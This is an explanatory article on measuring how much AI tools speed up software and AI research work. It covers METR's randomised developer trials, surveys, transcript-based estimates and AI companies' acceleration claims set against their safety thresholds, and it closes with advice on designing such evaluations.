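The recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They were idle for slightly more of the time.

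The evidence was against six other explanations, including outdated models and cheating (found in only 3 of 54 recordings). For the remaining nine it was mixed or missing. One of the nine, which also came up in the scribe studies, is that developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some developers said that AI made the work less effortful.

AI may also have made the tasks bigger, though this is unresolved. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. If the time rose by 19% and the code by 47%, the time per line fell by about 19% (1.19 ÷ 1.47 = 0.81). The extra lines might be useful tests or padding. But if larger tasks explained the slowdown, we would expect developers who said their tasks had grown to be slowed down more than the others, and they were slowed down less.

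Critics have argued that the trial's participants were too new to the tools. Only 44% had previously used Cursor, the main AI code editor in the trial. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But these comparisons are weak because the trial had only 16 developers, and learning to use the tool well could take more than 50 hours.

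A second criticism is that the result may not apply to other programmers. The interval only just excludes zero, and it does not account for the differences one would expect on other kinds of project. Becker and colleagues largely agree, and say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They cite two earlier trials that found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, but those used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server.

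### Why the follow-up probably understates the speed-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers had started using agents, AI tools such as Claude Code and Codex that can carry out a long series of steps on their own. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR published these results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
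|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The two later results are about 1.2x and 1.04x as multipliers. Both intervals include 1x, or no effect, but METR's main worry is that the estimates are probably too low, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

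Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals.

As mentioned earlier, 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, for fear that the coin flip would forbid AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 1.8 hours and the other three to half an hour:

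| Tasks submitted | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 h | 14.1 h | −30% |
| Only the seven that AI barely helps | 14 h | 12.6 h | −10% |

The trial would find the 10%, which is correct for the seven tasks but not for the developer's work as a whole.

Developers also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it is.

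METR notes that these problems seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The argument that the result is too low also depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up most. They overestimated its average effect in the first trial, but they could still be right about which tasks it helps most.

When developers hold back tasks from a study, AI looks less useful than it is, whereas a doctor who exaggerates the time a scribe saves makes the tool look better. Subtracting METR's late-2025 result from the time savings developers report would therefore overstate the perception gap.

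### What a clock shows when several agents run at once

Developers in the second trial also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand. With an agent, each needs 10 minutes of instructions, 50 minutes of the agent working alone, and 10 minutes of review. The developer starts the first agent, then the second, and reviews each result when it is ready.

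| What the developer records | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from start to finish of a task | 60 min | 70 min | +17% |
| Time until both tasks are done | 120 min | 80 min | −33% |
| Time spent instructing and reviewing | 120 min | 40 min | −67% |

The same afternoon can thus look like a slowdown, a 1.5x speed-up or a 3x speed-up. The first row is misleading because it counts the overlapping minutes twice. Which of the other two is right depends on how the developer spends the 40 minutes when both agents are running and neither task gives the developer anything to do. The last row is right if the developer does other useful work in that time. If the developer just waits, the tools have saved only 40 minutes, not 80.

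Both of METR's trials randomised tasks individually, which suits people who do one task at a time. Once people run several agents at once, an evaluator needs to time a whole batch of work or a whole day.

### How speed and value come apart

Even a perfect clock would not settle how much more a developer achieves, because people change what they work on when some tasks become cheap. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures:

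- *uplift on old tasks*, the speed-up on the work a person would have done before AI;
- *uplift on new tasks*, the speed-up on the work the person chooses now that AI is available;
- *uplift in value*, how much more valuable the person's total output has become.

In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an 8-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of both. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still divides the day equally and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

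The old tasks would now take 6 hours instead of 8, which is a speed-up of 1.33x. The new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, a speed-up of 1.5x. To calculate the value, METR assumes that documents and pull requests are worth more in combination:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or by a factor of 1.41. The three measures are further apart when AI has a larger effect. METR's second example has pull requests that take five hours by hand and one hour with AI:

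| | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| Uplift in value | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5x | 3x |

Value falls between the other two because the old tasks leave out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made quick, and the new tasks include work that would not have been worth doing by hand. METR calls an extreme case of such work, like the dashboard described earlier, a "Cadillac task".

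This order holds only if people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their work to produce the most value. The 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt that they know this. A developer who wrongly believes AI helps with some kind of task may do more of it and get less done overall.

Developers in METR's trials chose their tasks when AI was available but knew they might have to do them without it, so the trials do not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

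### What technical workers reported in 2026

In METR's survey of technical workers, the median answer was higher for speed (3x) than for value (1.4x to 2x). One would expect the speed figure to be higher if people answer a question about speed by thinking of the tasks they now do with AI.

One of the value questions was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. A third was about the fraction of the value. Someone who would have needed two months should answer one half to the third question, but the answers did not match as closely as METR had intended, so the wording of the question noticeably affects the results.

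Respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of about 1.3 in March 2025. That is close to the 1.25x implied by the 20% time saving that developers in the first trial wrongly believed they had made around then. The two groups answered different questions, and many respondents worked on projects where AI may have helped more. Still, the similarity is a reason not to rely on respondents' memory of 2025 as a baseline for measuring progress since then.

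METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group it examined. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff gave more realistic answers because they knew about the perception gap in its earlier trial. They might instead have overcorrected, or done work that AI helps less. The survey cannot show which explanation is right without measured results for the same staff.

METR also examined seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. A few extreme answers hardly affect a median, but selection bias could, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

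### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, which offers a way to estimate time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

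The averages for the seven people ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on how much more productive AI made them.

The denominator comes from time stamps. METR divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each one in which the person typed at least one message. It counted a window only once even if the person was using several agents, which avoids the double counting described above. But like the EHR rules for inactive time, this method can miss time spent reading. A developer who types one message and then studies the agent's code for 40 minutes gets credit for 10 minutes of work, or 20 if the next message falls in a new window. The method can also count breaks as work, since someone who types one line and leaves for coffee still gets credit for 10 minutes.

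The numerator is another AI model's guess, based on a summary of each transcript, at how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR compared the model's guesses with 34 estimates by its staff. They usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, and the model's were mostly higher. If the model's guesses were twice the true times, the 13x would be 6.5x and the 1.5x would be 0.75x, which is a slowdown.

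METR also asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All their answers were below the transcript estimates, whereas clinicians usually report larger savings than their logs show. But a transcript does not record how long the work would have taken without AI, so the transcript estimates are also guesses. These staff were also unusually likely to know that developers had overestimated such speedups in the past.

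Some of the work would never have happened without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, this was true of three and a half, which accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who spends four hours on work that AI speeds up 4x and four hours in meetings has an overall speed-up of only 2.5x.

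The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Running more agents may have caused the larger saving. It may also have made low-value tasks easier to take on, and seven people are too few to separate the two effects.

Epoch AI adapted the method for OpenAI's public Codex project, using finished pull requests instead of transcripts. It used AI models to estimate how long the work would take one engineer by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the core contributors' working days produced work estimated to take over 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also describes its estimates as an upper limit. For the median pull request, the highest of three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

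### Where measured speed-up stands in late 2026

The newest trial gave every participant the same task, which avoids the problem of withheld tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

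This result compares two AI models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. Multiplying the 1.8x by the 1.2x from late 2025 would not give that figure either, because the tasks, people and tools were different. A script's running time is also easy to measure, so an agent can try many changes and keep whatever works, but much research has no such quick test. Because the limit applied to active human time, the speed-up in calendar time may be different.

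The most recent randomised estimates for developers doing their own work with and without AI still appear to be METR's from late 2025, which put the reduction in task time at 4% to 18%. Those estimates are probably too low, and the speed-up with current tools is very likely larger. But the evidence that it is several times larger comes from surveys and from model-generated estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, and neither includes a measured time without AI.

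Faster coding may also create extra work for others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, similarly reports that most developers said in surveys that they felt more productive, while activity data showed that the same developers' review times rose steeply.

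A study that stops timing when the code is written misses the work of reviewing and correcting it. METR's 2025 trial included the time developers spent correcting their code after review, but not the time reviewers spent. That omission matters more if AI code needs more checking. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written pull requests that had passed a benchmark's automated tests.

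## Judging AI companies' estimates of how much AI speeds their research

Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

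The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a threshold to a doubling of overall progress in AI capabilities. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

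OpenAI's "High" threshold is an effect like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Neither this threshold nor the company's goal of an "automated research intern" specifies how much faster research must become. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A company could build such a system without knowing how much faster its research had become.

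The published evidence on how much AI speeds research comes from staff surveys, ratings by AI models, records of agents' tasks, benchmark scores and counts of code. None of it measures how long the work takes without AI.

### Asking the staff

Surveys suit a company that has to decide quickly about a new model. Staff can try the model before its release and answer in a few minutes. They also don't have to give up AI, which many developers in METR's second trial were unwilling to do. A randomised trial can take months, and by then there may be a newer model. By early 2026 Anthropic also had few alternatives to surveys, because its models had saturated most of its tests of their ability to work autonomously.

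Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines in detail. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have produced the same unanimous result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

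Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said this, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

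METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents. But contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could only shift the result towards less risk. If some of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, since its title named the safety level at stake and the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

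METR agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because there were still no credible reports, months after release, of the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. So even a precise answer to Anthropic's question would not show how much faster research was going.

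Anthropic has also asked staff about speed and output directly. In an earlier system card, heavy users of its tools reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x, because a few people gave very large figures. The 4x mentioned earlier for Claude Mythos Preview is the median increase in output that 130 research staff estimated in a March 2026 survey, which Anthropic published in *When AI builds itself*. According to Tokenfeed, the company believes the true gain is somewhat lower.

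The 4x figure measures time saved only if staff know how long their work would have taken without AI and would have done the same work anyway. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt the first condition, and its own survey gives reason to doubt the second.

Even an accurate 4x would not settle whether progress had doubled, because research also needs computing power. As an illustration, assume that the two matter equally:

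progress = √(research labour × computing power)

If AI quadruples labour, computing power stays the same, and labour has an exponent of one half, progress becomes √4 = 2 times as fast. If labour matters less than computing power and has an exponent of one third, progress becomes only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's belief that progress had less than doubled was therefore compatible with its staff's answers. But this conclusion depends on the exponent, which a staff survey cannot measure.

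### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Most of the companies' other figures describe some part of research, such as writing code. The effect on the whole depends on how much of the work that part makes up. If it takes a share *p* of the time without AI, and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If a project would take 100 hours without AI, and AI triples the speed of 40% of the work, those 40 hours shrink to 13.3 and the other 60 stay the same. The project then takes 73.3 hours, so AI makes the whole project 1.36 times as fast (100 ÷ 73.3).

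Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. If AI instantly did 40% of a 100-hour project, the rest would still take 60 hours, so the overall speed-up could never exceed 1.67x. To double the project's overall speed, AI would have to, for example, triple the speed of three-quarters of the work or do half of the work instantly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* applies the law to Anthropic, where human code review has become the new constraint.

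A company can easily put the wrong share into the formula, which needs the share of working time that the sped-up work would take without AI. In the example, that share is 40%, but with AI the same work takes 13.3 of the remaining 73.3 hours, or 18%. Suppose a company asks staff how they spend their time now, and they answer that 40% of it goes on work that AI makes three times as fast. Every 100 hours they work now would then have taken 60 + (40 × 3) = 180 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.8x. That may be correct for the work they do today, but it includes work they took on because AI made it faster.

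The formula also assumes that the parts of the job are done one after another. If an agent writes code while the researcher reads results, the project could finish sooner than the formula predicts.

### Letting Claude rate Claude's share of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes a different measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February.

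IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy whose finest level has 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works alone. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached level 5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

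A rating of this kind describes who does the work, and estimating time saved from it requires two more numbers. The first is how many hours each category of work would take without AI, since 26% of the categories could account for far more or less than 26% of the hours. The second is how much time people still spend on the work, since supervising an agent might take a tenth of the time the task would take by hand, or half of it.

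To see how much this leaves open, assume that the percentages are shares of the hours needed without AI, that people spend a tenth of the original time on the 26% that Claude leads, and that AI saves no time on the 10% where it is less than a collaborator. The result then depends mostly on the 64% in between:

| Speed-up where Claude collaborates | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3x |
| 1.5x | 1.8x |
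| 2x | 2.2x |

The same ratings are therefore compatible with results on either side of the doubling that matters for Anthropic's policy.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly the work changed. If many categories were already close to the boundary between collaborating and leading in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it at once. Claude also both investigates and grades, so it could misjudge Claude's contribution in the same direction at both steps. Anthropic could test this by having people grade a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's grade. It plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to internal data, to monitor measures such as this one.

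### Counting the tasks that agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often agents succeed at the work that the company's researchers give them. In October 2026, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

This measure comes closer to time saved than a rating does, because it combines a success rate with an estimate of how long the task would take by hand. But researchers also spend time giving instructions and checking results, including those of failed attempts. Suppose a researcher hands over ten tasks that would each take three hours. The agent completes 4.6 of them on average, and the researcher does the other 5.4 by hand, which takes 16.2 hours.

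| Instructing and checking, per task | Total time | Speed-up over 30 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 18.7 h | 1.6x |
| 30 min | 21.2 h | 1.4x |
| 90 min | 31.2 h | 0.96x (a slowdown) |

The researcher breaks even at 0.46 × 3 hours, or about 83 minutes per task. This is the same calculation as for draft replies to patients.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because a failed attempt may leave behind useful code or need only a small correction to succeed. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. A task that succeeds after one correction doesn't count as completed unaided, but it can still save most of a day.

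The success rate also depends on what people delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the average would be 52%. If they delegated three times as many monitoring tasks as coding tasks, it would be about 66%, even though the agents would be no better at either. OpenAI's September figures show that monitoring was among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August, so a change in the mix of tasks could account for some of the improvement.

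OpenAI's September figures are also uncertain because the company used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was unclear. Suppose the classifier could judge 60 of 100 tasks and found that 46% of those, or about 28, had succeeded. The success rate for all 100 could then be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on how many of the other 40 succeeded. Research with no clear right answer is probably more common among the tasks left out than among those judged.

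OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. An agent that repeats a failed experiment for eight hours adds as much to this total as one that does eight hours of useful work. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power by then.

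At OpenAI, researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for asking colleagues for help, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI knew of no other human support channel that had taken over the questions. These changes suggest that agents removed some interruptions. This evidence doesn't depend on guesses about how long work would have taken, but it also doesn't show how much time the agents saved.

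### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the research

The most dramatic figures are for the amount of code engineers produce. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 8x for the second quarter and acknowledged that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

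An increase in the amount of code equals a speed-up in research only if each line is as useful as before and the engineers produce everything else that research needs at the same increased rate. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the 8x figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, but others at METR dispute his assumptions. A commenter on his post argued that if coding was half of the work, and every advance needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could only double the total output, and with it the amount of code.

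If coding took up a share *c* of the work, speeding up coding alone could raise output by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *c*). For output to rise 45-fold along with code, coding would have to have been 98% of the work in 2024, which is not believable for a research company. Most of the added code must therefore be code that engineers would not have written by hand to get the same result. It might still be valuable, since more tests, better internal tools and quick prototypes can all improve research, but that value has to be measured in some other way.

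Two studies from outside the AI companies track what happens to code after it is submitted. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes were not simply broken, but weaker evidence that output doubled, because developers who have to submit twice as many pull requests can split one change into two.

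Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A manager who judged productivity by coding activity alone would therefore have overestimated how much more software developers were releasing.

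The partial-speedup formula shows that these figures need not conflict. If coding made up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

The study does not establish that this is the reason. Developers may also have written more code for each release, or spent time on unreleased software. But planning, review and testing could easily make up the other 64%, so the small rise in releases is no reason to doubt that coding itself got much faster.

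### Measuring progress by results

An evaluator can measure how quickly a company's models improve instead of adding up tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, the rate of progress on that scale has doubled.

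METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate (95% interval) | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
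| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Including unreleased models also changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it was about 1.7x in a recent system card, before the latest internal models were added. Anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

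This approach avoids counting activity that leads nowhere, but it compares the present with the past rather than with a present without AI. More staff, more computing power or a good idea could also speed up progress. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but said this guess was substantially uncertain.

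If both central figures are right, the pace of research rose by 0.9 times its old level, and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72. AI would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Applying the same 80% to the ends of the interval gives 1.4x to 2.4x. The speedup compared with having no AI at all would be somewhat higher, because researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period.

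Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may therefore depend on which comparison the threshold requires. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August statement as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. The 1.7x figure is more relevant to that comparison, since the 1.9x figure includes progress from all causes. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the assessment together with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The intervals are too wide to establish whether the true figure is above or below 2.

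The result should nevertheless make sceptics of the staff surveys less confident. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in a post by wunan, suspected that the 2x and 3x figures in the earlier system card were inflated. He argued that, taken at face value, they would mean progress had been faster than even the most aggressive forecasts, such as the *AI 2027* scenario, had predicted. By November 2026, in Mowshowitz's reading of METR's results, progress was several months ahead of that scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows these estimates, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. The survey estimates may still have been too high when Anthropic collected them, but the pace of progress they imply is no longer a good argument against them.

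Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR took no payment, had extensive access to internal data, and could state its main conclusions freely. It also listed the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what that evidence showed.

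## Designing an evaluation of how much AI speeds up work

None of the AI companies' figures includes a measurement of how long the work takes without AI. To get one, an evaluator has to make several choices, most of them before anyone starts work. The steps below cover those choices in order.

### Writing the claim before the trial

The evaluator first decides what to measure, because AI can affect time, output and value differently. A hospital that wants to add appointments needs to know the minutes saved per visit. A software firm may care more about how many finished changes reach its customers. An AI company near a safety threshold needs to know the effect on overall progress, which depends only partly on time saved per task. The evaluator also decides whether the result should describe the people who use the tool or everyone offered it. Random assignment, as in the UCLA scribe trial,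 directly supports only a result for everyone offered the tool.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for the final claim. It includes the people and tasks, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. An evaluator can fill in everything but the numbers in advance. For example, the claim might be "Permission to use a certain coding agent changed active working time by X per cent over six weeks, compared with working without generative AI, among experienced engineers at one company fixing bugs that take under four hours." By contrast, "AI makes our engineers three times as productive" leaves out the tasks, the comparison and the period.

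The comparison also needs a precise definition. Search engines now show AI answers above their results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, warns that this can expose a control group to AI. Participants may also use AI at home or swap tips. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues blocked AI sites on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally. The evaluator should also keep the AI model version fixed, or record every change.

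### Choosing what to randomise

An evaluator can randomise tasks, people or periods such as weeks.

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each person serves as their own comparison, so a few people are enough | People withhold tasks, and parallel agents make single tasks hard to time |
| People | Captures a whole way of working | Needs many more people, and keen AI users may refuse to join |
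| Periods | Each person serves as their own comparison, and the clock can cover a whole week | People may postpone work until they have AI again |

The guidelines recommend choosing a unit of randomisation large enough to contain any spillover. A "no AI" task gets some help from AI if the developer reuses code that an agent wrote for an earlier task. If colleagues share such code, the evaluator may have to randomise whole teams.

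A waiting list is a version of the third option. Tai-Seale and colleagues chose one for their San Diego trial of draft replies partly because every volunteer would eventually get the tool, which could reduce dropout. But people who know they will soon get a tool may behave differently while they wait, so the researchers also followed the volunteers' colleagues who were not in the pilot.

Randomising by week whether AI is allowed is probably the best compromise for developers who run several agents at once. Each developer can commit to a batch of tasks before finding out whether that week allows AI, which limits how much work they postpone.

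### Fixing the task and the standard of quality

Two groups given the same task may produce different work. In the late-2025 trial by METR, some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing, depended on whether they could use AI. An evaluator should therefore define what counts as finished before the random assignment. Someone who doesn't know whether AI was allowed should then judge the result. Hong and colleagues did this by mixing the two groups' samples before staff assessed them.

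In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five data scientists, all co-authors of the study, tried to reproduce one result, specified in advance, from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. Nobody worked on a paper they had seen while selecting papers for the trial. Each paper went to two or three people, with at least one attempt by hand and one with a coding agent. The researchers had no verified answers apart from the papers themselves, so the trial shows how quickly people finished but not how often they were right.

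### Timing reading, waiting and parallel work

An evaluator should record the person's active time, the elapsed time until someone accepts the result, and the time agents spend running. Active time must include silent reading. Rules that stop counting after a short period of inactivity leave this out, so a sample is worth checking against screen recordings. The total should also include the time colleagues spend reviewing the work.

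In the trial by Nadgir and colleagues, sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent, so the agent cut the time by about 53%. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent needed no help after being set up and started. Suppose one of those sessions lasts 50 minutes and the person spends 35 of them waiting. The same work would take about 105 minutes by hand. The speed-up is 2.1x if the person just waits, but 7x (105 ÷ 15) if the person can do equally useful work in those 35 minutes.

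### Recording refused and unfinished tasks

The evaluator needs a list of all the work that developers could have submitted, including tasks they held back because they did not want to do them without AI. Developers can describe the held-back tasks and forecast their times without agreeing to randomise them. Comparing these forecasts with those for submitted tasks gives a rough idea of what the trial is missing.

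When developers forecast how much AI will shorten their tasks, they seem to have some idea of which tasks it will help most, even if they exaggerate how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

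Unfinished tasks can also distort the result. Nadgir and colleagues set a three-hour limit, and 5 of the 25 sessions without AI reached it, while none of the sessions with AI did. Suppose four tasks take 2 hours each without AI, and a fifth would take 6 hours but is stopped at 3. The recorded average is 2.2 hours, while the true average is 2.8. If every task takes an hour with AI, the measured speed-up is 2.2x instead of 2.8x. An analyst can reduce this error with methods that treat the fifth time as "at least three hours".

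When people abandon tasks for other reasons, the evaluator can calculate the result twice, once assuming those tasks would have been quick and once assuming they would have been slow. If the conclusion changes, the trial has not settled the question.

### Measuring the perception gap in the same trial

Collecting forecasts and self-reports takes little extra work once a trial is running. Before random assignment, participants can forecast how long each task will take with and without AI. After each task, they can estimate how long it took and how long it would have taken under the other condition. At the end, they can estimate the average effect. The questions should use the same units and definition of working time as the measured times. Otherwise, part of the gap between estimated and measured times will come from differing definitions, as probably happened with after-hours work in the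 scribe studies.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used separate groups for predictions and measurements. The researchers planned for about 600 people to make predictions. Another 1,001 people were randomly assigned to do the tasks with or without a chatbot, while a hidden timer ran. People overestimated how much AI would help with simple tasks. Using separate groups prevents experience in the trial from influencing the predictions, but it can only show whether the average prediction is wrong. An evaluator has to question and time the same people to learn whether those who expect the largest savings get them.

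The two conditions also differed in more than AI use. People working without AI could not copy and paste, which may have slowed them down and made AI look more helpful than it was.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Task times vary enormously, and a few very long tasks can dominate an average. Analysts therefore usually work with the logarithm of the time, which also turns a percentage reduction into a fixed difference. The number of tasks needed in each condition is about

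*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²

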